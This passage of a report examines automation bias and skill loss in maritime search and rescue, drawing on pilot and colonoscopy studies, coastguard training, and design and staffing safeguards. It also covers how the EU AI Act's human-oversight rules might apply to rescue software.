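| Questioning callers | Working out a position from what the caller can describe | Frequent, though fewer cases require a position from the caller's description |
| Handling a boat or aircraft | Holding a course, speed or position | Every trip, but a close approach to a person only when the crew finds one |
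| Judging an odd case | Matching reports and proposing a plan | Rare, and each case is different |

Automation can remove the easy cases from the work of questioning callers. When a phone sends its position automatically, the officer no longer has to ask what the caller can see or how long ago they left the beach. The officer still has to ask these questions if the phone has no data connection, as happened with many phones in the Channel in 2021, and those callers may be the hardest to locate.

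Handling a boat depends largely on hand-eye coordination, while planning a search or judging an unusual case depends on reasoning and memory. Studies of pilots suggest that these two kinds of skill fade at different rates.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

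Airline pilots who use automation keep flying, so their skills might hold up better. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. They flew with different parts of the automation switched off, and the researchers introduced faulty instruments without warning.

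| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Hold assigned courses, speeds and altitudes on arrival, using the automation | Errors on 5 of 144 assignments |
| Do the same without the autopilot or its guidance display | Errors on 13 of 144 assignments |
| Tune a radio beacon for navigation | 15 of 16 pilots succeeded |
| Identify the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 got it wrong |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 did not |
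| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 strayed by more than 300 feet |
| Fly safely with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 set off the stall warning |

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, although only two said they practised at least sometimes with all of these aids off. None practised navigating by radio beacons alone, and only one completed that part of the test without a significant error. The pilots generally remembered how to operate the equipment, but some lost track of where they were or what they had to do next.

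The faulty altimeter is the closest parallel to a bad search plan. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters. The other five all strayed from their altitude. A search planner could find a drift map odd and still not ask a nearby ship about the wind.

About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may preserve these skills by actively following what the automation does. That is plausible, but inattention in the simulator could have caused more errors even in pilots who had not lost any skill.

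The study also lacks an earlier test of the same pilots, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. All of them reported considerable training in beacon navigation, but their recollections do not measure how skilled they were after it. The test was harder than a normal flight in one respect, because the copilot was told not to point out problems.

Hand-flying skills may also decay. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots with contrasting levels of practice and training fly a 45-minute approach and landing, and found that practice and training significantly affected performance. Pilots can therefore fly acceptably by hand and still be worse than colleagues who practise more.

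The navigation results are a warning for ships' officers who take every position from a satellite receiver, but not direct evidence about them. The grounding of the Royal Majesty also does not show that its officers had lost the skill of fixing a position another way, because people can fail to cross-check a position even when they know how.

### Doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can mark suspicious spots on the live video, much as it can mark possible swimmers for a drone operator.

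Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without the software during about three months before its introduction with 648 done without it during about three months after.

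The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. If nothing else had changed, the doctors would have missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one.

But in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They might just have changed their habits.

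Poland had suspended its national screening programme during the study, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The study had no comparison group of centres without the software, so it could not show whether detection fell there too.

In the months after the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the original 28.4 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it also suggests that lost skill is not the whole explanation. A change in the patients or the pace of work could have lowered detection rates both with and without the software. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

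The researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions, in their reply to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) and other correspondence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also treats the result as a signal from a single before-and-after study.

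*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, tested how doctors perform after the software is taken away. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using the software, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

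| Doctors | Before the software | While using it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the software was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in the Polish study may have been temporary, because it occurred while the doctors were still using the software on other days. Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies, which provide the strongest evidence for a fall and the strongest evidence that it does not last.

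However, the Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of roughly 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The researchers originally planned 688 examinations per phase in each group to detect a change of 5 points, but a standard calculation for two independent groups gives nearly 1,400. The trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in detecting them.

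Even a temporary drop would matter in sea rescue, because a lookout could miss a swimmer before their attention recovers. Lookouts might have detection software on some days and not on others, as the Polish doctors did. But the size of the effect may be very different at sea, because the doctors found something in about a quarter of their patients, while a lookout may go many flights without seeing a person in the water.

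### Learning with the software switched on

The less experienced Norwegian doctors provide some evidence on whether software help keeps novices from learning a skill. They found more polyps with the software, and did no worse afterwards than before they used it. But they also gained experience over roughly two years, which could have hidden some harm from the software, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

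Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with detection software and doctors who had trained conventionally. Those who had trained with the software later performed better when working without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. Still, the study shows that training with an aid does not always leave people dependent on it.

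Software might help trainees by showing them what they missed, which real searches rarely do. A trainee lookout could watch recorded drone video, mark every possible swimmer and then see what the detector found. Trainees who see the detector's boxes before marking the video themselves may learn to look for the boxes instead of swimmers. Levartovsky and Kopylov raised this concern about trainee doctors in a letter published alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues.

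### What coastguards teach about planning by hand

Coastguard training documents suggest that at least two services saw value in learning to plan without software. HM Coastguard's *Maritime Search Planning Part 2*, an undated set of trainer notes, describes a five-day course in which trainees work out the search area and coverage by hand, with charts, pencils and worksheets, before they open SARIS, the planning program. According to the notes, this is not a "button pushing" course, and SARIS is useless to anyone who does not understand the principles behind it.

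The trainees then enter one of their hand-calculated searches into SARIS and compare the results. According to the notes, the results should differ slightly, mainly because the program has better tidal data, but the leeway values should be the same. Trainees can therefore learn how much disagreement is normal, and would know to look for a mistake if the two search areas were ten miles apart.

The notes warn that a leeway formula such as 0.07 × wind speed + 0.04 still gives a drift of 0.04 knots when there is no wind, so the planner has to set the leeway to zero. Otherwise, the program would move the search object 0.4 nautical miles in ten hours for no physical reason. A planner who has only chosen a search object from a list, and has never worked through the formula, has little reason to suspect this error.

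New Zealand taught similar skills. The learning outcomes in NZSAR's *Marine SAR Technical Learner Notes* (2021) include plotting positions on a chart, using leeway tables and calculating coverage.

To learn what planners can still do a year after training, a service would need to test them without the planning software and record the results. Course notes show only what trainers meant to teach. The U.S. Coast Guard's required drift exercises would not provide evidence of unaided skill, because staff do them in the software. The Channel disaster does not provide it either, because nobody made a formal search plan that night.

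### Which skills a service could let go

Losing a skill is not always harmful. According to van de Sande and colleagues, when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilots. In their view, reallocation becomes unsafe only when an organisation fails to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is missing or wrong.

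Plotting drift by hand is a good candidate for automation. It is slow and introduces errors, and the time might be better spent questioning the crewmate who last saw a missing deckhand. One example in HM Coastguard's trainer notes, on estimating a sweep width between two values in a table, correctly calculates a step of 0.32 but then gives 0.43 as the amount to add.

A service that gives up hand plotting needs a reliable backup for when the software is unavailable. If two planning systems are each down 1 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If they share a power supply or a weather server that fails 0.1 per cent of the time, that fault alone will disable both for almost nine hours a year. Planners could use paper worksheets in a power cut, but only if they still knew how.

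A backup does not protect against a wrong answer that looks normal. If the planner enters "raft" as the search object when the deckhand is in the water without one, a second program given the same entry will also plan a search for a raft. To catch the error, a person needs a rough idea of the right answer. At the leeway speeds in the earlier example, wind would carry a raft 8 nautical miles in ten hours and a person only 2. An officer who can do that multiplication in their head could spot the mistake without being able to draw a full plot.

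This suggests that a service could accept the loss of precise plotting skills but should keep the ability to estimate drift and question a result. But planners may learn to estimate drift through plotting. Bainbridge holds that such knowledge develops only through use and feedback, which suggests that planners who stopped plotting would lose both skills. If she is wrong, short exercises in estimation would be enough, and they would take much less time than full manual plans.

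Simulators can supply some of the missing practice. Casner and colleagues cite a study by Boet and colleagues in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, which found that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator. Bainbridge thinks that even a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process. In simulated searches, the trainer also knows where the missing person is and can tell the planner how far off the plan was.

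But practice on familiar faults may not prepare people for unfamiliar ones. The pilots who said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better with the faulty instruments than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest this may be because airlines practise only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge points out that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and recommends teaching general strategies instead. For example, a rescue planner could practise asking which entry would change the map most, rather than memorising what to do when a particular data feed fails.

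### A direct test for search planners

The pilot studies are the better guide to search planning because planners, like pilots, have to track a changing situation and recognise when information is wrong. These studies give good reason to expect that such abilities fade without practice, but they cannot show how quickly planners would lose them. The colonoscopy studies are more relevant to lookouts and drone operators.

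To test this directly, researchers would measure how well planners work without software at the end of their training, then randomly assign them either to use only the software or to use it and also plan a practice case by hand every month. Both groups would repeat the unaided test after three, six and twelve months. A third group that did very little planning of any kind would help separate the effect of automation from the effect of having few cases.

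The cases could contain the same errors as the proposed test of automation bias. The researchers would also measure how far the planner's search area was from the object and how long the planning took. They should score these results separately from whether the planner noticed the errors, because the pilot studies suggest that a person can carry out a procedure correctly and still miss a fault.

A study could test how well drone operators and lookouts detect targets without software soon after they have used it, then again after several weeks without it. If their performance dropped at first but recovered by the second test, the cause was probably a habit of relying on the software. If it stayed low, lost skill would be more likely. Newcomers have no earlier skill to lose, so the study would need to separately compare those who trained with the software and those who trained without it.

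Researchers should also measure how quickly planners recover a skill with practice. A service could safely let hand plotting lapse between refreshers if an hour with a worksheet brings back most of the skill, but not if recovery takes a week, because planners couldn't relearn it in time if the software failed during a search.

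## Safeguards in design, training, staffing and law

A planner who can still estimate drift may catch a wrong search area, but only if they can see the wind data and entries used in the forecast and have time to question them. Better displays, training, staffing and procedures can help, and European Union law will soon require some of these for certain systems. Nearly every safeguard takes time, which a person in cold water may not have. The added times in the table are estimates, not measurements.

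| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Showing uncertainty and the age of data | Trusting a precise forecast that rests on poor data | Seconds of reading in each case |
| Asking for the operator's judgement first | Adopting the program's answer without thinking | A minute or more, unless the program is still calculating |
| Explaining the advice | Accepting or rejecting advice without knowing its basis | Reading time in each case |
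| Setting alert thresholds by the cost of a miss | Missing a person the software did not flag | Flying time for each extra false alert |
| Planting test targets | Lookouts who no longer expect to find anyone | Seconds for each target |
| Practising with failed automation | Not checking a program that usually works | Training hours only |
| Manual drills | Loss of planning skill | Training hours only |
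| Independent review | Errors that the first officer cannot see | Minutes, often while craft are travelling |

### Uncertainty, old data and explanations

When the Royal Majesty's receiver lost the satellite signal, only a few small letters on the display showed that it was now estimating the ship's position. A search planning program could make old data harder to overlook by showing the age of the wind forecast on the map. A planner who sees that the forecast is 12 hours old has a specific reason to ask a nearby ship for a wind reading.

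There is some evidence that showing operators how a system's confidence changes helps them use its advice. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid that advised them on dealing with ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The pilots who saw these changes stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a first response that was not working.

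A confidence figure helps only if it reflects the likely errors, and it would not show that the planner had entered a raft as the search object when the man had none.

Operators can also mistake old data for live data. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, proposes running a copy of an uncrewed ship's decision software ashore. If the link to the ship were lost, the copy would simulate what the ship was probably doing until the link returned. This could keep an operator oriented for a minute or two, but Porathe warns that the simulation would soon become obsolete. An operator who took it for live data would repeat the error of the Royal Majesty's officers, so the display should label the simulation as such and count the seconds since the last real signal.

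Explanations of AI advice have a mixed record. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), volunteers judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

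*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which volunteers solved mazes with a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a difficult answer easier to check. A planner could not easily check a list of twenty factors behind a drift map, but could check "raft, 8 nautical miles downwind in ten hours" by multiplying the raft's drift speed by the time. The short explanation may also remind the planner that the deckhand had no raft.

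Reading even a good explanation takes a coordinator's attention away from radio calls. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* proposes a design for software that estimates the operator's workload and adjusts what it explains and when. If that estimate were wrong, the software could withhold a critical warning from a busy coordinator.

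*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 papers and concluded that to oversee a system, an operator needs the authority and ability to intervene and reverse a faulty decision, as well as an understanding of the system.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

An operator who forms an opinion before seeing the program's advice has something to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI system. To make them reflect, the researchers had some participants decide before seeing the advice, some wait for it and some request it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding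 thought.

A less encouraging study of professionals, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Having to answer first made them more attached to their own answers but no better at telling good advice from bad. It did not lengthen the task, perhaps because they would have examined the image anyway.

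Time pressure complicates the choice further. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and found that a deadline changed which forms of assistance helped most. A method that works in an unhurried experiment may therefore fail during a Mayday call.

For search planning, a sensible compromise is to have the planner estimate a rough direction and distance while the simulation is running. If the estimate and the simulation result differed by several miles, the planner would check the entries without assuming that either answer was correct. The same rule would suit a drone operator poorly, because the operator would have to write something down before every alert while the aircraft flew on.

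### How many false alerts to accept

A detector's threshold should depend on what a miss costs compared with a false alarm. In the earlier worked example, a two-hour search for a person in the water had a 13 per cent chance of success, or about 0.11 per cent for each minute of flying. This gives a rough rule for when to break off and look at an alert:

minimum probability worth checking = chance of success per minute × minutes per check

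If each check takes two minutes, the minimum is about 0.2 per cent, or one true alert in 500. In the ten-hour detection example, one alert in 20 was true, more than 20 times this minimum. A crew that ignored such alerts because 95 per cent were false would be using its flying time badly.

The calculation assumes that a closer look will show whether an alert is true, and that the service knows how often alerts are true. It also leaves out the effect on the crew. Saghafian and colleagues cite driving research suggesting that over-cautious alarms are better avoided because they can undermine vigilance. A service could reduce this effect by letting an observer dismiss obvious floats from a still picture, so that the aircraft turns only for the doubtful ones.

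The right threshold for making a detour changes during a search. When the helicopter reaches water where the person is much more likely to be, each minute of normal searching becomes more valuable, so a detour must offer a higher chance of finding the person to be worthwhile. The search mission coordinator is better placed than the software company to adjust the threshold.

### Planted targets and practice with faults

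Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then immediately tell the screener whether they spotted the weapon. A rescue service could similarly insert images of swimmers into drone video. This would address lookouts' tendency to miss rare targets and give them feedback that real searches seldom provide.

*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) supports a version of this idea. After short bursts of practice in which targets were common and volunteers learned whether each answer was right, they missed fewer targets during the longer stretches when targets were rare. Several other attempts to make volunteers more careful with rare targets failed.

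Inserting images of false targets during a real rescue is risky, because they could cover the actual person or send a helicopter to an empty position. Brief practice with them on the flight out would avoid most of that danger. Testing how well a camera works in fog still requires mannequins in the water, because inserted images cannot be used to measure this.

Coordinators need practice with faulty software, because being told that a program can fail may have less effect than experiencing its errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people supervise a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had encountered some of the program's errors during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

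A coastguard could include such failures in its exercises, using the same kinds of case as the proposed test of automation bias. The faults would need to vary, because the airline pilots described earlier showed no measurable benefit from practising with familiar ones. Most cases should contain no fault, or trainees may learn to reject sound plans.

Manual drills also prepare planners for times when the software produces no result. A monthly one-hour drill would take each planner 12 hours a year. No trial has shown how often search planners need such practice. A service could start with monthly drills and hold them less often if planners' test results did not decline.

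### A second officer who starts from the evidence

The value of a second review depends largely on whether the reviewer makes a separate judgement. Reading the first officer's conclusion and agreeing with it adds little. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students did no better than individuals at resisting a faulty aid.

Suppose a planner overlooks 30 per cent of wrong entries. If a second officer examines the evidence afresh and is just as likely to miss an error, only 9 per cent get past both. If the second officer instead accepts the plan without checking it in two cases out of three, about 23 per cent get through. The 9 per cent figure holds only if the officers' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely if both heard the same misleading briefing.

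The reviewer should therefore see the witness statements, positions and times before seeing the proposed search area. When reviewing a closure, they should compare the number and descriptions of the people rescued with those in the original calls, which nobody did for Charlie in 2021.

Such a review needs an officer with time to do it, which someone already running three cases would not have. According to the Department for Transport, network commanders in Fareham oversee all of Britain's coordination centres and can move staff between them. When a coordinator outside Dover leads a small-boat case, they now have a dedicated line to Dover and access to its calls, radio traffic and aircraft video. The same arrangement could let a reviewer elsewhere examine the original evidence instead of relying on a tired colleague's summary.

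### When the drift map and a sighting disagree

Suppose a crewmate seemed sure he last saw the missing deckhand at midnight, so the planner did not allow for the crewmate having misread the clock. At 7:10 a.m., a yacht's skipper reports an orange object, possibly a person, that vanished behind a swell. The position is 7 nautical miles outside the search area, back along the fishing vessel's track. The drift software shows only a 1 per cent probability that the deckhand is there.

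The coordinator judges that the yacht would be 30 times as likely to make such a report if the deckhand were there as if not. By Bayes' rule, odds of 1 to 99 become 30 to 99, or a probability of about 23 per cent. An officer who trusts the map might instead dismiss the report as a sighting of a float.

The helicopter has the speed and sweep width of the aircraft in the earlier example. Flying there and back takes about 10 minutes, and another 20 minutes is enough to search 3 square nautical miles at a coverage of 1.

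| Use of the next 30 minutes | Chance he is in the area | Probability of detection | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search around the sighting | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Continue in the original area | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The detour is about five times as likely to succeed, even though the deckhand is probably not there. It would be the better choice if the probability that the deckhand is there were anything above roughly 5 per cent, so the coordinator does not need an exact estimate of the skipper's reliability.

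The screen should place the sighting on the drift map and show how old both the report and the wind data are. It should also let the planner test which change in the entries would make the map match the sighting. Moving the last sighting from midnight to 11 p.m. shifts the possible starting points by up to 8 nautical miles at the vessel's speed of 8 knots. The mapped drift area then includes the yacht's position, which gives the coordinator reason to doubt the recorded time rather than the skipper's report.

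The procedure should require the coordinator to record how credible the report is before rerunning the program. The coordinator should ask the skipper how long the object was visible and whether it moved, and ask the yacht's crew to stay and keep watching. The helicopter can leave while the coordinator asks these questions. A lifeboat should keep searching the original area, because the object may still turn out to be a float.

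Meanwhile, a second officer should read the log and what the skipper said without hearing the coordinator's conclusion, then call the crewmate again about the time. This doesn't delay the search, since the helicopter is already on its way. If the crewmate admits he may have misread the clock, the second officer can ask for more craft at the sighting. The helicopter can turn back if the yacht recovers an orange fishing float.

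If 20 minutes of searching finds nothing, the probability that the missing man is near the sighting falls to about 10 per cent, which still justifies another pass. After a second failed pass it falls to about 4 per cent, and the original area becomes roughly as good a choice. These figures assume the passes are independent, but glare that hid him on the first pass could hide him again, so the crew should make the second from another direction.

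### Which actions should wait for approval

The helicopter's detour was easy to reverse, so it could begin before the review was complete. Releasing a lifebuoy needs stricter rules because a swimmer can die while waiting for a decision. Suspending a search does too, because a hasty decision may leave someone to die.

Consider a drone that carries one lifebuoy. Suppose that waiting a minute for an operator reduces a real swimmer's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Dropping the lifebuoy beside a float costs 3 points on average, because the drone might have found the real person later. If the alert has a probability *p* of being true, and the operator would judge it correctly, immediate release is better when:

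0.05 × *p* > 0.03 × (1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above 0.375. A detector whose alerts are true only one time in 20 should therefore wait for the operator. If the drone carries several lifebuoys, wasting one does little harm, so waiting is harder to justify.

Porathe suggests that the software controlling a ship should begin its preferred action and let the operator overrule it, with a countdown showing when the decision is due. A rescue drone could likewise fly to the swimmer while it waits for the operator's decision, and hold back only the drop. Porathe also describes a ferry control that stops the vessel and lets it drift to help someone overboard, which could avoid the thruster problem in the Stockholm drills. Porathe had not tested the alarm display with users.

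The countdown has to be long enough for a person to respond. Saghafian and colleagues cite driving research in which people needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control. A drone that waited only ten seconds would release the lifebuoy before an operator busy with another aircraft could intervene.

| Action | Approval | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a sighting and keep the camera on it | None | The drone continues |
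| Fly a drone to a possible swimmer | None, but an operator can recall it | The drone continues |
| Release one of several lifebuoys | None after a countdown | The drone releases it |
| Release the only lifebuoy after a doubtful alert | Operator | The drone keeps watching and calls another operator |
| Merge two incidents | An officer who has compared the original calls | Both incidents stay open |
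| Suspend a search | Coordinator and an independent reviewer | The search continues |

No program should suspend a search because a countdown has expired. The coordinator can reopen a suspended case, but by then the person may have drifted farther and the aircraft may have returned to base. A 15-minute review takes little time from the search if it starts while the helicopter is refuelling. But waiting for the review can endanger a crew that is out in dangerous weather, so the craft's commander should remain free to leave for safety without closing the case.

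### HM Coastguard's training on bias

HM Coastguard already trains its officers to recognise two biases that these procedures are meant to counter. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. An officer who thinks a boat is safe, for example, may mistake a similar boat for the one that called. Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that events are following their usual course despite signs of disaster. An officer may assume, for instance, that a tenth frightened caller is exaggerating too.

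According to the Department for Transport, confirmation bias has been part of search mission coordinators' training since 2013. New and senior maritime operations officers also learn about it. HM Coastguard ran additional sessions in June and August 2021 as small-boat crossings increased. On the night of the Channel disaster, three months after the August sessions, staff were still widely discounting callers' distress. The training may have prevented other mistakes, but attending it did not guarantee that officers would question their beliefs.

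The U.S. Coast Guard first taught the normalcy bias training to all of HM Coastguard's operations staff in April 2024, and they can still watch a recording. The training is now part of the courses for new officers, and HM Coastguard plans to add it to annual professional development. Staff who work on small boats must complete professional development twice a year, which can include debriefs and exercises during a watch.

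The department says regular reviews of operational standards and performance ensure that the training works. If reviewers find a breach of procedure, HM Coastguard shares the lesson and updates the course. It also collects feedback from trainees. But the department gives no comparison of officers' decisions before and after training, so the training's effect on bias is unmeasured. A reviewer who would notice a skipped question may still miss that an officer disbelieved the answers.

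Research in other fields suggests that training may help. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students a single session of training against confirmation bias, some before an unannounced business case and others after it. Those already trained were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted the initial hypothesis. However, the students had time to study a written case, and a watchkeeper may have to judge a shouted call in seconds.

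Training aimed at automation bias has had a narrower effect. In the experiment with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka and colleagues also taught some of the students about the bias. Those students followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid, but they missed just as many events that it failed to announce. A similar course might lead a coordinator to question a bad search plan but not lead a lookout to scan the sea when the detector gives no alert. The department lists no course on over-reliance on software.

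HM Coastguard could test whether its training works by using the same scripted distress call in exercises before and after the course. In half of the exercises, the call would follow several exaggerated ones. If the training works, fewer officers should downgrade the scripted call afterwards. The exercises should also include false alarms, so that officers cannot get a perfect score by launching a lifeboat for every call.

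### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further than a training programme by placing legal duties on companies that supply certain systems, which it calls high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these providers must design the systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

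- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The wording on automation bias applies more clearly to a coordinator who accepts a bad recommendation than to a lookout who misses something the software did not flag, because the lookout has no output to question. The student experiment suggests that awareness of the bias is also less effective at preventing the lookout's kind of mistake. As with the response to a lost link, no single "safe state" suits every situation at sea.

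It is also unclear how anyone would prove compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to set standards for when oversight is effective or when a person has recognised automation bias. A signed training record would show that an officer had heard of the bias, but not whether they would notice it during a rescue. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A supplier can add a clear warning, but the coastguard decides how many incidents an officer must handle alone.

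The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Another article requires measures to support staff's knowledge of AI, but under the 2026 amendment organisations do not have to guarantee any specific level of knowledge, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and even then with exceptions. A coastguard that wanted a second officer to approve a search suspension or a merger of two incidents would have to make that rule itself.

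### Whether the Act reaches sea rescue

Point 5(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls by people, or that dispatch emergency first response services or set priorities for dispatching them. It lists police, firefighters and medical aid as examples but does not mention coastguards.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) make coverage more likely. They leave it mainly to member states to designate emergency services, but say that these "may also include" organisations that provide search, rescue and evacuations. None of the examples under point 5(d) is maritime, so the last column below is an interpretation.

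| Tool | Closest example in the draft guidelines | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Software that rates the urgency of a distress call | An assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Transcription of a distress call | Transcription that picks out keywords but does not classify the call | Outside the entry |
| Drift map without recommendations | A model of how a wildfire may spread | Outside the entry |
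| Program that recommends where to send craft | A wildfire system that recommends where to send staff | High-risk, if it counts as AI |
| Drone display that marks people in the water | A display that shows a commander where casualties are | Exempt or outside the entry |
| Program that matches duplicate incidents | None | High-risk if it classifies calls or affects dispatch |
| Survival model used to end a search | None | Unclear |

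The boundary between a map and a recommendation resembles one in automation research, where failures harmed performance more once software began recommending actions. But the Act applies only to AI systems, which infer from their inputs how to produce an output. It may therefore cover a program that learned from past searches but not an older drift simulation that follows fixed equations, even if both give a coordinator the same bad advice and carry the same risk of over-reliance.

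To interpret "emergency calls", the Commission draws on telecommunications law, which includes texts and video as well as voice. A phone call from a sinking boat fits this description, but a radio Mayday or a beacon signal fits it less clearly. Software that uses a Mayday or beacon signal to decide which lifeboat to send could still be covered by the wording on dispatch.

Ending a search is the least certain case, because a survival model does not classify calls and suspending a search is not obviously a way of dispatching a service. Using the model to decide which of two groups a coastguard should reach first would come much closer to setting priorities. The same calculation could so face stricter rules at the start of a rescue than at the end, where an error is harder to correct.

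A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. For example, the draft treats a program that advises a human call-taker as high-risk. Some preparatory tools are exempt, including one that interprets weather risks before human analysts and a commander decide where to place resources. A supplier that relies on such an exemption must document its assessment and register the system, as Legal 500 explains.

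These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements for Annex III systems, including human oversight, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Older systems are generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline should apply to most coastguards' existing software, if it is high-risk. It is less clear whether it applies to private bodies that do the same work, such as the charity that runs the rescue coordination centre in Bremen, Germany.

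Suppliers still lack much of the detail they need. As of 20 November 2026, the Commission had not adopted its final classification guidelines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready, and the others were still in development.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which may matter where a navy or air force carries out rescues. It does not bind HM Coastguard's use of software in Britain. If coastguards on both sides of the Channel bought the same program to match duplicate calls, the French centre might have to meet Article 14 while the Dover centre set its own rules.
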